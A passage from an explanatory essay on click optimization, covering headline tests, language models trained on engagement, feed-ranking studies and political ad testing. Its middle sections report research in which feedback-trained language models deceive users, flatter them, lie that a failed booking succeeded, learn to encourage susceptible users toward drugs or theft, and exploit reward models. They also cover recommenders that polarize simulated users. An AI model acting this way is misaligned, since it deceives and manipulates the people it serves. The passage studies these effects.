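Matias and colleagues report that many publishers adopted headlines like those of Upworthy's most successful stories, which they could do without running their own tests. In March 2015, Upworthy's co-founder Peter Koechley apologized, saying "sorry we kind of broke the internet last year". The next year, Facebook announced that it had changed its ranking to make posts in such styles less visible.

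Old test results also contain information about readers that a bandit never uses. Jung and An gave a language model pairs of Upworthy headlines, with the winner first in each, and asked it to describe the kind of reader whose clicks had produced those winners, including what attracted that reader and what put them off. They then used such descriptions to judge other pairs. A writer with such a description has a model of the audience, even though it comes entirely from click counts.

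### Language models that write for a live test

Newsrooms now use language models to write some of the candidate headlines. Chartbeat's *What AI Headline Testing reveals about audience engagement* covers tests from January to June 2025. In tests that included AI-written headlines, the AI headlines won 27 percent of the time and the originals won 26 percent. Winning AI headlines had an average lift of 55 percent, compared with 50 percent for the winners of tests without AI.

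Chartbeat sells the tool that suggests these headlines, and it relies on users to report which ones AI wrote. Newsrooms that use AI may also differ from those that don't, and both lifts partly reflect the winning headlines' luck. Judging by these figures, the AI headlines seem to have been about as good as the human ones.

A language model can do better when it writes many versions and receives guidance from earlier tests. Lee, Samson and colleagues (2026), in *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing*, describe a system for advertisements at Meta, the company that owns Facebook:

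1. The system gives a language model an ad written by a person and asks for five versions that would do better.
2. A scoring model, trained on the advertiser's past A/B tests, ranks the five.
3. The language model receives the ranking and writes five more versions, aiming to beat the leader.
4. The scoring model ranks all ten, and the top one goes to a person for review. The system runs these steps many times to collect enough ads.
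5. Thompson sampling tests the approved ads on real users.

The main experiment compared 40 AI-written ads with 10 written by people. The best AI-written ad got 45.1 percent more engagement, such as clicks, than the best human-written ad. The advantage was 46.7 and 36.2 percent in two further experiments.

Some of that advantage comes from having four times as many attempts. If the AI and human ads had been equally good on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percent, the best of 40 would still have beaten the best of 10 by about 9 percent. AI wrote all six of the top ads, but that would happen by chance about a quarter of the time. The extra attempts probably don't explain all of the 45 percent gap, though, and being able to produce 40 decent ads cheaply is itself an advantage.

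The scoring model was poor at predicting the winner. The ad it ranked highest finished 43rd out of 50. Its top 30 included five of the six ads that beat the best human-written ad, but 30 ads picked at random would include at least five of them about 22 percent of the time. The live test made up for this by measuring each ad directly.

### Training the writer on clicks

In that system the language model never changes. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, went further and trained a language model to write ads that get more clicks. They began with about 7 million pairs of human-written ad texts. Both texts in a pair had appeared with the same image and targeting, so the researchers could attribute a difference in clicks to the words.

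From these pairs they trained a reward model, which reads a text and gives it a score, r. Training adjusts the scores so that they predict which text in a pair got the higher click rate:

$$P(\text{text 1 beats text 2})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of 0.28 means a 57 percent chance. Next, the language model wrote new ads and the reward model scored them. After each batch, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring text more likely. Penalties discouraged long texts and writing very different from the model's original style.

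The reward model picked the better text in new pairs only about 57 percent of the time. Meta tested the resulting language model, AdLlama, in a ten-week trial with 34,849 American advertisers, giving some of them AdLlama and the rest an earlier model that imitated selected ads. AdLlama still raised the click rate by 6.7 percent, from about 3.1 to 3.3 percent of views. The 95 percent confidence interval for the increase runs from under 1 percent to about 13 percent.

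Some of the extra clicks could have come from choosing among more candidates rather than from better writing. Advertisers with AdLlama created an average of 19.9 ad variations, compared with 16.8 without it, and Meta's delivery system favours the variations that perform best.

Training for too long made the ads worse. The reward model's scores kept rising, but the text became irrelevant or repetitive, probably because the language model had learned to produce text that the reward model scored too highly. Jiang and colleagues used a second reward model and human judgments to choose a version of the language model from before this happened. Those checks can catch nonsense, but a fluent ad that misleads people could pass them.

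A language model trained this way can do much more than a bandit. Suppose a promise of effortless results sells a diet pill. A bandit can't apply that lesson to a skin cream, but a language model can do so immediately, because the same network writes both ads. The language model has also already learned a lot about flattery, guilt and fear from a vast amount of human writing before it gets any clicks, so training on clicks only has to make it use them more often.

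AdLlama learned from a single batch of old data, all of it written by people. Jiang and colleagues suggest feeding the results of the model's own ads back into training, which would automate the loop of writing, testing and copying.

In *Generate to Explore, Select to Exploit*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a system at the Chinese company Baidu that combines a bandit with a language model that writes headlines. They trained a reward model on 8 million pairs of headlines with different click rates, then used it to train the language model to write several varied headlines for each item. The bandit uses Thompson sampling to test these against the original headline, and once enough clicks have come in, another model picks a headline for each user. On a platform with over 100 million daily users, the system raised clicks by 2.57 percent and the time people spent on the content by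 0.87 percent.

Baidu's training also penalizes a headline if a separate model classifies it as unsafe or factually inconsistent. This protection depends on that model's accuracy, because a misleading headline it misses still receives the full reward for clicks.

### Does the training make writers more deceptive?

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open language models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, to win over an audience, then checked how often the models deceived it. The three tasks were writing a sales pitch from a product description, a campaign statement from a candidate's biography, and a social media post from a news article. The model wrote two versions each time, and twenty people simulated by GPT-4o mini chose the one they preferred.

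The researchers trained each model on the majority's choices. In a second method, the model also learned to predict the simulated people's comments. Afterwards, GPT-4o checked messages about 1,024 new products, candidates or articles. Human judgments agreed with GPT-4o's on 88 of 100 sampled messages. The table gives the share of messages that contained false or misleading claims:

| Task and model | Before training | Trained on choices | Trained on choices and comments |
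|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches, Qwen | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Sales pitches, Llama | 2.3% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Campaign statements, Qwen | 5.7% | 7.0% | 7.2% |
| Campaign statements, Llama | 5.1% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Social media posts, Qwen | 1.7% | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| Social media posts, Llama | 7.8% | 6.6% | 5.5% |

In five of the six rows, deception increased with both methods, even though the models were instructed to remain truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Populist language in the campaign statements also increased, from 27 to 30 percent for Qwen and from 23 to about 25 percent for Llama.

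El and Zou emphasize relative increases, which can look dramatic when the starting rate is low. The 57 percent increase in misleading sales pitches from Qwen means about 15 pitches out of 1,024 instead of 9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The increase in false posts from Qwen, from about 17 to 49, is much too large to be due to chance.

More successful text also wasn't always more deceptive. Llama's posts became more popular with the simulated audience while false claims in them became rarer. Qwen's sales pitches became slightly more misleading but won only 50.1 to 50.5 percent of comparisons with the untrained model's pitches. When the researchers described the simulated people by age, income and similar facts instead of by biographies, misleading sales pitches and populism still increased on average, but election disinformation did not.

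Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons (56 percent). This confirms that the training made the text more appealing, but it doesn't show that false claims were the reason. Real customers may know enough about a product to recognize a false claim, and El and Zou suggest that training on their feedback could lead to less deception.

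### Finding the few who respond

Training on feedback can also teach a model whom to manipulate. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with a safety-trained version of Llama. In each round, the model talked with simulated users, who gave some of its replies a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers then trained it to produce more replies like the ones users liked and fewer like the ones they disliked.

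In one setting, users told the chatbot about a temptation, such as taking drugs or stealing. Most gave good ratings to sound advice, but a few gave them to encouragement to give in. Even when only 2 percent of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage those users and still gave nearly everyone else appropriate advice.

A plain bandit choosing one reply for everybody would have learned to avoid encouragement, because the other 98 percent of users would have rated it badly. The language model could treat users differently because it received a description of each one and learned which details went with which ratings. Many of the descriptions hinted that the susceptible users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the targeting also emerged without that hint.

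In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking system failed. Users gave bad ratings when it admitted the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. When another language model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of their trips instead. Mixing in ordinary safety training didn't help much either, even when it made up three quarters of the data in the setting about temptations.

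Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often failed to detect these changes. When only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the trained model's scores were no different from the original's. Tests that use typical conversations rarely include the details that trigger the harmful behaviour.

The users in these experiments were language models, and the researchers decided what kinds of reply they would reward. The experiments therefore show that this training can find users who reward harmful replies, but not how common such users are among real people.

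### The flattering version of ChatGPT

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that real users had rated highly. It withdrew the update within days. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

User feedback influenced the update at two stages, the first of which was training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and several other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

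The second stage was a choice between finished versions. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reports that engineers made many candidates and kept the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. OpenAI then ran A/B tests on some of its users, who preferred the answers from a version called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. A bandit rewarded for either user preference or daily return would also have chosen HH.

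The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to praise users and keep conversations going. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy then, so it had to weigh the team's impressions against good metrics. It favored the metrics and finished releasing HH on April 25.

Users immediately complained that the model flattered them absurdly. OpenAI acknowledged that it had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company decided that Sunday to withdraw the update, started the rollback on Monday, April 28, and finished it in about a day. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that teams inside the company blamed the training for giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked.

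The A/B test may have measured users' preferences correctly despite the complaints, which came from OpenAI's most vocal users. Most people may have kept enjoying the flattery. The test compared how much people liked each version and how often they returned, but neither measure could show whether the answers were good for them.

The rollback didn't remove the problem entirely, because it restored a March version that was also sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking with ChatGPT during 2025. HH was the default for only a few days, so it probably accounts for few of them. Nor can we tell from such cases how many of the crises would have happened anyway.

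OpenAI promised to block future launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when A/B tests looked good. In August 2025, it said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* that it cared more about whether people had done what they came for than about clicks or time spent. It would still track how often they returned, one of the measures that had favoured HH.

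## Does optimizing for clicks change what people believe or want?

The A/B test that favoured the flattering version of ChatGPT couldn't show how the answers affected people, and any optimizer that relies on quick responses has the same limitation. A click arrives within seconds, but a cancelled subscription or a lower opinion of the other political party comes later, and usually nobody can trace it to the headline or post that contributed to it.

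### Clicks and subscriptions

*Engagement vs. Commitment* (Yan and Miller, 2026) followed 119,913 registered readers of a major European newspaper for 40 weeks in the late 2010s. A language model scored the newspaper's 62,801 articles from 1 to 5 for us-versus-them language, such as setting "elites" against "ordinary citizens". About one article in twenty scored 4 or 5.

Comparing people who read polarizing articles with people who don't would be misleading, because keen readers click on more of everything and also subscribe more often. Yan and Miller therefore used two instruments, which are outside influences that change how many polarizing articles people read but, the researchers assume, don't affect their subscriptions in any other way.

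1. The supply of articles: the researchers worked out each reader's favourite topics from the early weeks of data. In some weeks the editors happened to publish more polarizing articles on a topic, so readers who liked that topic came across more of them.
2. An election: the paper's home country held a federal election, while a neighbouring country with the same language did not. For two weeks, readers at home had more reason to click on heated political articles than readers next door.

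With the supply instrument, each extra click on a polarizing article raised the time a reader spent on the site that week by about 11.6 percent, although this result was only just statistically significant. New subscriptions did not detectably change. Readers opened more articles but didn't visit on more days.

With the election instrument, each extra click lowered the chance of subscribing that week by 1.6 percentage points. Cancellations also rose, but the election changed subscribers' reading too little to estimate the increase reliably.

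The 1.6-point figure describes the people whose reading the election changed. It can't apply to a typical reader, because only 0.63 percent of those who hadn't yet subscribed did so in an average week. The election added about 0.15 polarizing clicks per home reader per week, which works out to a fall of 0.24 points in the weekly subscription rate, more than a third of the usual rate.

The election might have reduced subscriptions for another reason, such as the wide availability of free political coverage. Yan and Miller reply that home readers used the site more during the election. This makes the alternative less likely but doesn't rule it out, since people can read more free articles and still see less reason to pay. The gain in time and the loss of subscriptions were also measured in different weeks and among different readers, so the study doesn't show both happening to the same people.

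The newspaper did not use algorithmic headline tests, so no bandit was involved. Yan and Miller estimate that a reader's extra attention brings in one to three cents of advertising revenue, while one polarizing click during the election loses an expected $6.72 in subscription revenue, if a new subscriber is worth $420. These results suggest that a bandit's reward based on clicks or reading time would leave out the much larger subscription loss. Editors might not notice the loss either, because in the raw data, people who clicked on more polarizing articles also subscribed more.

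### Do people want what they click on?

For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated the tweets in random order, saying how each one made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

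The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the most recent ones, in standard deviations:

| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The ranked political tweets were also more hostile to the reader's opponents and made readers feel worse about those opponents. People wanted the ranked feed's political tweets less, yet Twitter's internal tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with that feed. Overall, though, they liked the ranked selection slightly better, and its tweets made them feel happier as well as angrier.

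Ranking by what people say they want would not remove all the hostility. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the same tweets by participants' stated preferences, anger and hostility both fell. But nearly all of the fall in hostility came from showing fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common.

Some kinds of engagement reflect people's wishes better than others. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X about their basic values, such as tradition or caring for others, and used a language model to find the values expressed in posts. People's values correlated at 0.30 with those in posts from accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with those the algorithm amplified. The mismatch was larger for Democrats than for Republicans.

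Replies may be part of the reason. People tended to like and repost things that matched their values, but they showed almost no such tendency when replying, presumably because people often reply to argue. Replies made up only about 7 percent of the responses, yet Twitter's published formula gave a predicted reply up to 27 times as much weight as a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest a loop in which people argue with posts they dislike and the algorithm then shows them more of those posts. They haven't tested this, and their data on individual behaviour cover only 961 responses from 149 people. Still, a bandit rewarded for replies could easily choose different posts from one rewarded for likes.

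Twitter's algorithm predicted how each user would respond to each tweet, so none of these results tests a plain bandit. A plain bandit would amplify hostile posts only if the audience as a whole responded to them more than to other posts.

### Do ranked feeds change attitudes?

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of 1,256 X users during the 2024 American election campaign. The users installed a browser extension that could rearrange their feeds. A language model checked each political post for eight warning signs, including contempt for the other party, support for undemocratic practices and support for political violence. A post with at least four signs counted as hostile.

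After three days with a normal feed, some participants saw far fewer hostile posts for a week, while others saw extra ones. Control groups kept their usual feeds. Participants then rated how warmly they felt towards supporters of the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. Compared with controls, ratings were 2.1 points higher among participants who saw fewer hostile posts and 2.5 points lower among those who saw more.

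Both confidence intervals come close to zero, so either result alone would be weak evidence. But the two experiments found matching effects in opposite directions, and short surveys inside the feed gave consistent results. Anger also rose or fell by about 5 points on a 100-point scale while people used the feed, though the researchers found no change in emotions after the experiment. About three quarters of participants noticed no change in their experience of X, so few could have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

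The feed could therefore change people's feelings with little effect on the numbers a platform tracks. Participants liked 5.5 percent of the posts they saw when the feed contained extra hostile posts, compared with 4.5 percent in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. Time on the site and the number of replies didn't clearly change either. Piccardi and colleagues also found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. On those figures, a bandit would be rewarded for showing political posts, but not for choosing hostile ones over moderate ones. It might still spread a lot of hostility, because about a third of the political posts in participants' normal feeds counted as hostile.

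In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one increased engagement and moved political opinions 0.12 standard deviations to the right. For example, 25 percent of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 percent of those who stayed.

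Switching the algorithm off did not move opinions back, probably because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them afterwards. The sample was not too small to show a change, since this half of the experiment had about three times as many participants as the other. Lasting changes in whom people follow may also explain why a large study on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election found no effect on attitudes when it replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one. Everyone in that study had already been using the algorithm.

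Neither switch changed how people felt about the opposing party, which seems to conflict with Piccardi and colleagues' result. But their experiment moved only hostile posts, whereas turning off X's algorithm changes nearly everything in the feed. Some of those changes may cancel out.

The shift to the right is evidence that a feed can change opinions, but not that optimizing for engagement caused the change. X's algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted traditional news organizations. Gauthier and colleagues note that platforms may differ partly because their owners have different aims.

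### The argument that algorithms make people predictable

These experiments measured side effects, but the computer scientist Stuart Russell has made a stronger claim, most prominently in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He argues that an algorithm that maximizes clicks can succeed either by learning what people like or by changing them so that they become easier to please. He suggests that people with extreme political views are more predictable than moderates, so the algorithm can get more clicks by making people more extreme.

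The argument depends on three assumptions: some preferences produce more clicks than others, what people see changes their preferences, and the algorithm receives credit for clicks that come after the change. A plain bandit does not receive credit for those later clicks.

Suppose that a site can show a reader an ordinary story or an inflammatory one. Three percent of readers click on the ordinary story, and reading it doesn't change them. Only 2 percent click on the inflammatory story the first time they see one, but seeing it gives them a taste for such stories, and 6 percent click the next time. Over two visits, 100 readers would produce 6 clicks on ordinary stories (3 + 3) or 8 on inflammatory ones (2 + 6). A system that plans ahead values each story like this:

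$$\text{value of a story}=\text{chance of a click now}+\gamma\times\text{expected later clicks}$$

The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the system gives to later clicks. If γ is close to 1, the system shows the inflammatory story first, even though that gets fewer clicks early on. A bandit that credits only the immediate click has a γ of 0, so it shows the ordinary story, which has a 3 percent chance of a click, compared with 2 percent for the inflammatory one. Because later clicks don't count, the bandit isn't rewarded for giving up clicks now to change anyone's taste.

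Predictable users are also less useful to a plain bandit than to a system that models each user. A system that can predict exactly what each person will click on can show each of them something different. A plain bandit shows everyone the same top-performing item, so it would gain more if its users became more alike than if each became more predictable.

Some real recommenders plan ahead. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2022) reports that companies including YouTube and Meta have worked on recommenders that use reinforcement learning to increase long-term engagement. The paper gives two reasons why some preferences bring more engagement: more content may be available to satisfy them, or people with strong tastes may engage more than people with mild ones.

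The evidence that planning systems exploit this comes mostly from simulations. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh simulated a news recommender that learned from long-run clicks. It learned to polarize simulated users with early recommendations and then show them stories that suited their new views. Evans and Kasirzadeh had built the users so that certain stories would polarize them, so the simulation shows that a planning system can discover and use such an effect if it exists, but not that real readers respond this way.

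The field experiments don't settle the matter because they measured engagement, feelings and opinions, but not whether people's clicks became easier to predict. When Carroll and colleagues published their paper in 2022, nobody had measured how much real recommenders change people's preferences in undesirable ways.

### How a short-sighted system can still change people

A system can change what people want without any incentive to do so. Carroll and colleagues simulated users whose tastes changed with what they saw, and compared a recommender that planned ahead with a short-sighted one. The planner pushed almost all the users towards one kind of content, and the short-sighted recommender pushed them the same way, but less strongly. With random recommendations, tastes stayed more varied and drifted in the other direction. On the paper's measure of unwanted change, the planner scored 35 percent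 worse than the short-sighted recommender.

A bandit can also act as if it had planned ahead, because its click rates average new readers with readers it has already changed. Suppose that, in the example above, the bandit chooses between ordinary and inflammatory stories for many weeks and the same readers keep returning. During exploration, some of them see inflammatory stories and acquire a taste for them. Once these readers account for more than a quarter of the inflammatory stories' showings, the recorded click rate for those stories passes 3 percent and the bandit starts to favour them, even though it never credited a first showing with a later click.

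Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, demonstrated this effect in a small game. In each round, a learner chooses to defect or cooperate, and its reward also depends on its own previous choice:

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | +0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gives half a point more in the current round, but cooperating raises the next reward by one point. A learner that maximizes only the current round's reward should always defect. Cooperating is like showing the inflammatory story first, because both give up some reward now to improve conditions later.

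One of the learners kept a single running estimate for each choice and usually picked the higher one, so it was in effect a two-armed bandit. In three of five runs, it cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time. Because it tended to repeat its last choice, it mostly cooperated just after cooperating, when the reward was 0, and mostly defected just after defecting, when the reward was −0.5. Its estimate for cooperating was therefore as high as its estimate for defecting, or nearly so, even though defecting would have given a higher reward in any given round.

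This shouldn't happen in an ordinary headline test, where the arms start again with each article. It could happen with a bandit that chooses among the same kinds of content for months.

Selection among algorithms can also favor behavior that raises later rewards. Krueger and colleagues trained many learners at once, each to maximize only its immediate reward, and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Without this selection, the learners almost always defected, as intended. With it, large groups often ended up cooperating, because learners that happened to cooperate had higher scores when the best were chosen for copying.

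They found a similar pattern in a simulated news site, where seeing a type of article increased a user's interest in it and people who disliked what they saw visited less. Because the researchers had built these effects into the simulation, interests changed even without selection, but selecting the most accurate recommenders made interests change faster and further.

Companies select algorithms in much the same way. Milli and colleagues note that platforms use A/B tests to find the ranking algorithms that keep people coming back. If one version happens to give people stronger tastes, and those people return more often, the company will keep it, even if the algorithm is short-sighted and the company doesn't know why it won. Nobody knows how often this happens. The selection is probably slow, because long-run measures are noisy, as they were in Bing's tests.

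Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent the effect by rotating learners among separate copies of the environment, so that no learner could benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in the small game but not in the simulated news site. A headline test that reassigns readers for each article does something similar by accident. If Monday's headline makes some readers want more outrage, all of Tuesday's candidates meet the same changed audience, and Monday's winner gets no credit for the change.

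### People who learn from likes

Social media users also learn by trial and error. William Brady and colleagues (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, analysed 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. They trained a classifier to recognize moral outrage, then checked whether people posted more of it after their outraged tweets drew unusually many likes and retweets.

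People expressed more outrage after their outraged tweets got more feedback, but the effect was small. If an outraged tweet got twice as much feedback as usual, the person who posted it expressed about 2 to 3 percent more outrage the next day. For somebody who expresses outrage in 10 percent of their tweets, that would mean an increase to about 10.3 percent. Something else, such as a growing scandal, could both anger people and bring them more likes, so Brady and colleagues also ran experiments on a simulated social network with 240 participants. Participants rewarded for choosing outraged posts learned to choose them more often.

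Someone who learns this way behaves somewhat like a bandit, with different kinds of tweet as the arms and likes as the reward, though people also have a model of other people. In politically extreme networks, where outrage was common, users responded less to likes and seemed to copy the behaviour around them instead.

This learning changes which posts the algorithm has to choose from. A ranking algorithm that spreads outraged posts brings their authors more likes, and those authors then write more of them, even if no reader's opinions have changed. Milli and colleagues point out that their study may underestimate the algorithm's long-run effect, because the chronological feed they used for comparison already contained tweets by people who might have learned what the algorithm rewards.

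### When audiences adapt

Readers can also learn to ignore a style, which may be one reason Upworthy's click rates fell as the site aged. But Jung and An's results suggest that similar kinds of headlines kept winning there.

Adaptation limits how much a trick can gain, but it doesn't necessarily lead the optimizer to drop the trick. If readers respond by leaving, its results can even seem to improve. Krueger and colleagues mention an outlet whose inflammatory stories attract people with extreme views and drive moderates away. Suppose that a site has 1,000 readers, half of whom like harsh headlines, and that half of the others eventually leave because of them:

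| | Readers who like harsh headlines | Other readers | Clicks on a harsh headline | Click rate, harsh | Click rate, calm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 500, of whom 3% click | 500, of whom 1.2% click | 21 | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| Later | 500, of whom 3% click | 250, of whom 1.2% click | 18 | 2.4% | 2.0% |

In both groups, 2% of readers click on a calm headline. Harsh headlines have a slightly higher click rate at first and a clearly higher one later, although no reader's preferences have changed. The click rate rises, but the site loses a quarter of its readers and gets fewer clicks in total. With calm headlines, it would have kept all 1,000 readers and received 20 clicks.

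To notice this, the site would have to show one group of readers only calm headlines for months and compare their return rate with that of other readers. If about half of readers normally return each month, detecting a 1 percent relative fall would take about 160,000 people in each group, by the rule of thumb for test sizes.

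## How much harm can a weak optimizer do?

A message that affects each person only slightly can still do a lot of harm if enough people see it. Political advertising is the easiest case to calculate, because researchers have estimated both how much the effects of ads differ in surveys and how many votes ads win in real elections.

### From survey answers to votes

Hewitt and colleagues estimate that an ad changes people's answers in a survey about 100 times as much as it changes their votes. In the 2020 races below the presidency, the average ad raised its candidate's share of support in the survey by 1.51 points, a figure that *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* corrects from 1.53. By contrast, showing a voter a television ad once in a Senate race raises the candidate's expected vote share by only about 0.015 points. The researchers derived that number from the cost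 of advertising:

1. Earlier research estimated that a Senate campaign spends about $200 on television ads for each net vote, meaning a one-vote change in the candidate's lead.
2. Showing an ad to one person costs about 3 cents. If half of the viewers vote, reaching one voter costs 6 cents, so $200 pays for about 3,300 showings to voters.
3. One net vote per 3,300 showings is 0.03 percent. Someone who switches from one candidate to the other changes the lead by two votes, so the effect on vote share is half as large, or 0.015 points.

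For presidential ads, the same method gives a ratio between 60 and 130, depending on which estimate of the cost per vote it uses.

Suppose that ten million people each see a Senate ad once and that half of them vote. If ads differ as much in the field as they do in surveys, relative to the average, they would have these effects:

| Ad | Votes won | Change in the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Average ad | 750 | 1,500 |
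| Ad chosen from five by a test with 1,000 people per ad | 920 | 1,840 |
| Ad 50 percent better than average | 1,125 | 2,250 |

Replacing an average ad with one that is 50 percent better therefore adds 375 votes and changes the lead by 750. That could decide only an extremely close election, such as the 2000 presidential election, when George W. Bush won Florida by 537 votes. But campaigns show their ads many times. If every showing had the same effect, ten showings of the better ad would add 3,750 votes.

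### What testing is worth to a campaign

Hewitt and colleagues also simulated how a Senate campaign should divide its money between testing ads and showing them. They assumed each ad costs $15,000 to make and each survey respondent costs $2.50. In one example, a campaign spends $1 million showing ads in a state where 5 million people vote. Making six ads instead of one and testing them on 20,000 people costs an extra $125,000 and gains about 1,500 votes, or $83 per vote. Without testing, the campaign would pay about $200 per vote.

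In the simulations, the best plan was to spend 10 to 13 percent of the media budget on making and testing ads. A campaign that wrongly believed all ads were equally good would spend nothing on tests and win noticeably fewer votes. A campaign that overestimated the differences between ads lost far fewer votes, because the extra tests still helped it choose a better ad.

Large campaigns benefited most and paid around $50 less per vote than small ones. The $125,000 test in the example would use a quarter of a $500,000 budget but only 2.5 percent of a $5 million budget, and the larger campaign would then show the winning ad to far more people. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that testing increases the influence of money in elections. This harm can occur even if none of the ads are deceptive.

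All these gains depend on the assumption that, when ads run outside a survey, the differences between them shrink in the same proportion as their average effect. Hewitt and colleagues know of no test of this assumption. They cite research in which the messages that did best in surveys also tended to do best at changing behaviour, but that research didn't compare large numbers of campaign ads in real elections. If an ad that is 50 percent better in a survey is only 10 percent better on television, its advantage in the ten-million-person example falls from 375 votes to 75.

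### Field experiments find almost no effect

Even the average effect may be close to zero. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined the results of 40 field experiments on American campaigns and added nine of their own. Most of the experiments tested mail, phone calls or visits to people's homes, with fewer on television and online ads. These are the averages from the existing experiments, in percentage points:

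| Election and timing | Effect on votes or support | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Ballot measures | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |
| Primary elections | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |

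The first row amounts to about one voter persuaded in every 800 contacted. Kalla and Broockman also found an average effect of zero in general elections in their own experiments, all on door-to-door canvassing. They suggest that by election day, voters have heard most of the arguments they care about and can use the candidates' parties to decide. Primaries and ballot measures don't have party labels to guide them, so a persuasive message can have more effect.

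One objection is that campaigns do persuade people, but opposing campaigns persuade them back. Kalla and Broockman reply that most of the experiments randomized individual voters. An opponent doesn't know who received the extra contact, so it can't aim its response at those people alone.

These results don't contradict the estimate of 0.015 points per showing. The top of the interval in the first row is more than 30 times that estimate, so the experiments could easily have missed an effect that small. By the rule of thumb for test sizes, an experiment would need about 178 million voters in each group to detect it, more than have ever voted in an American election. The estimates of cost per vote come instead from comparing places where one side advertised more heavily than the other.

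The second and third rows suggest that optimizing for immediate responses can be misleading. A campaign that tests messages in the spring and measures responses immediately may choose the message with the largest effect that week, even if the effect is gone by November. Only a few experiments measured both early and late effects, so the table can't show how well the best early message predicts the best late one.

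Trial and error is sometimes better at finding people who can be persuaded than at finding wording that persuades. The canvassing organization that worked with Kalla and Broockman ran large field experiments early in the campaign to find groups of voters who responded, then concentrated on them. This seemed to work in some elections, although it was hard to predict which groups would respond. The method also needs far more money and data than a headline test.

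### When small effects add up

Manipulative page designs can do more harm than political ads at the same scale. The mild dark pattern that Luguri and Strahilevitz tested raised acceptance by about 14 percentage points, even counting everyone who quit as a refusal. Among ten million visitors, that would be 1.4 million extra sign-ups. Even if the effect on real purchases were only a hundredth as large, 14,000 more people would buy, compared with 375 extra votes from the better political ad.

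Competition between optimizers can limit their effect on who wins an election. If two campaigns each choose an ad that is 22 percent better than average, their gains roughly cancel out. But voters still see both sides' ads, so if each campaign found that attacking the other side's supporters worked best, the hostility would add up.

Noisy counts and audiences that tire of a trick also limit an optimizer. Neither protects people from a trick with a large, immediate effect, such as hiding the refusal button. A short test can detect the effect despite the noise, and the harm happens before people adapt.

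### How do stronger persuaders compare?

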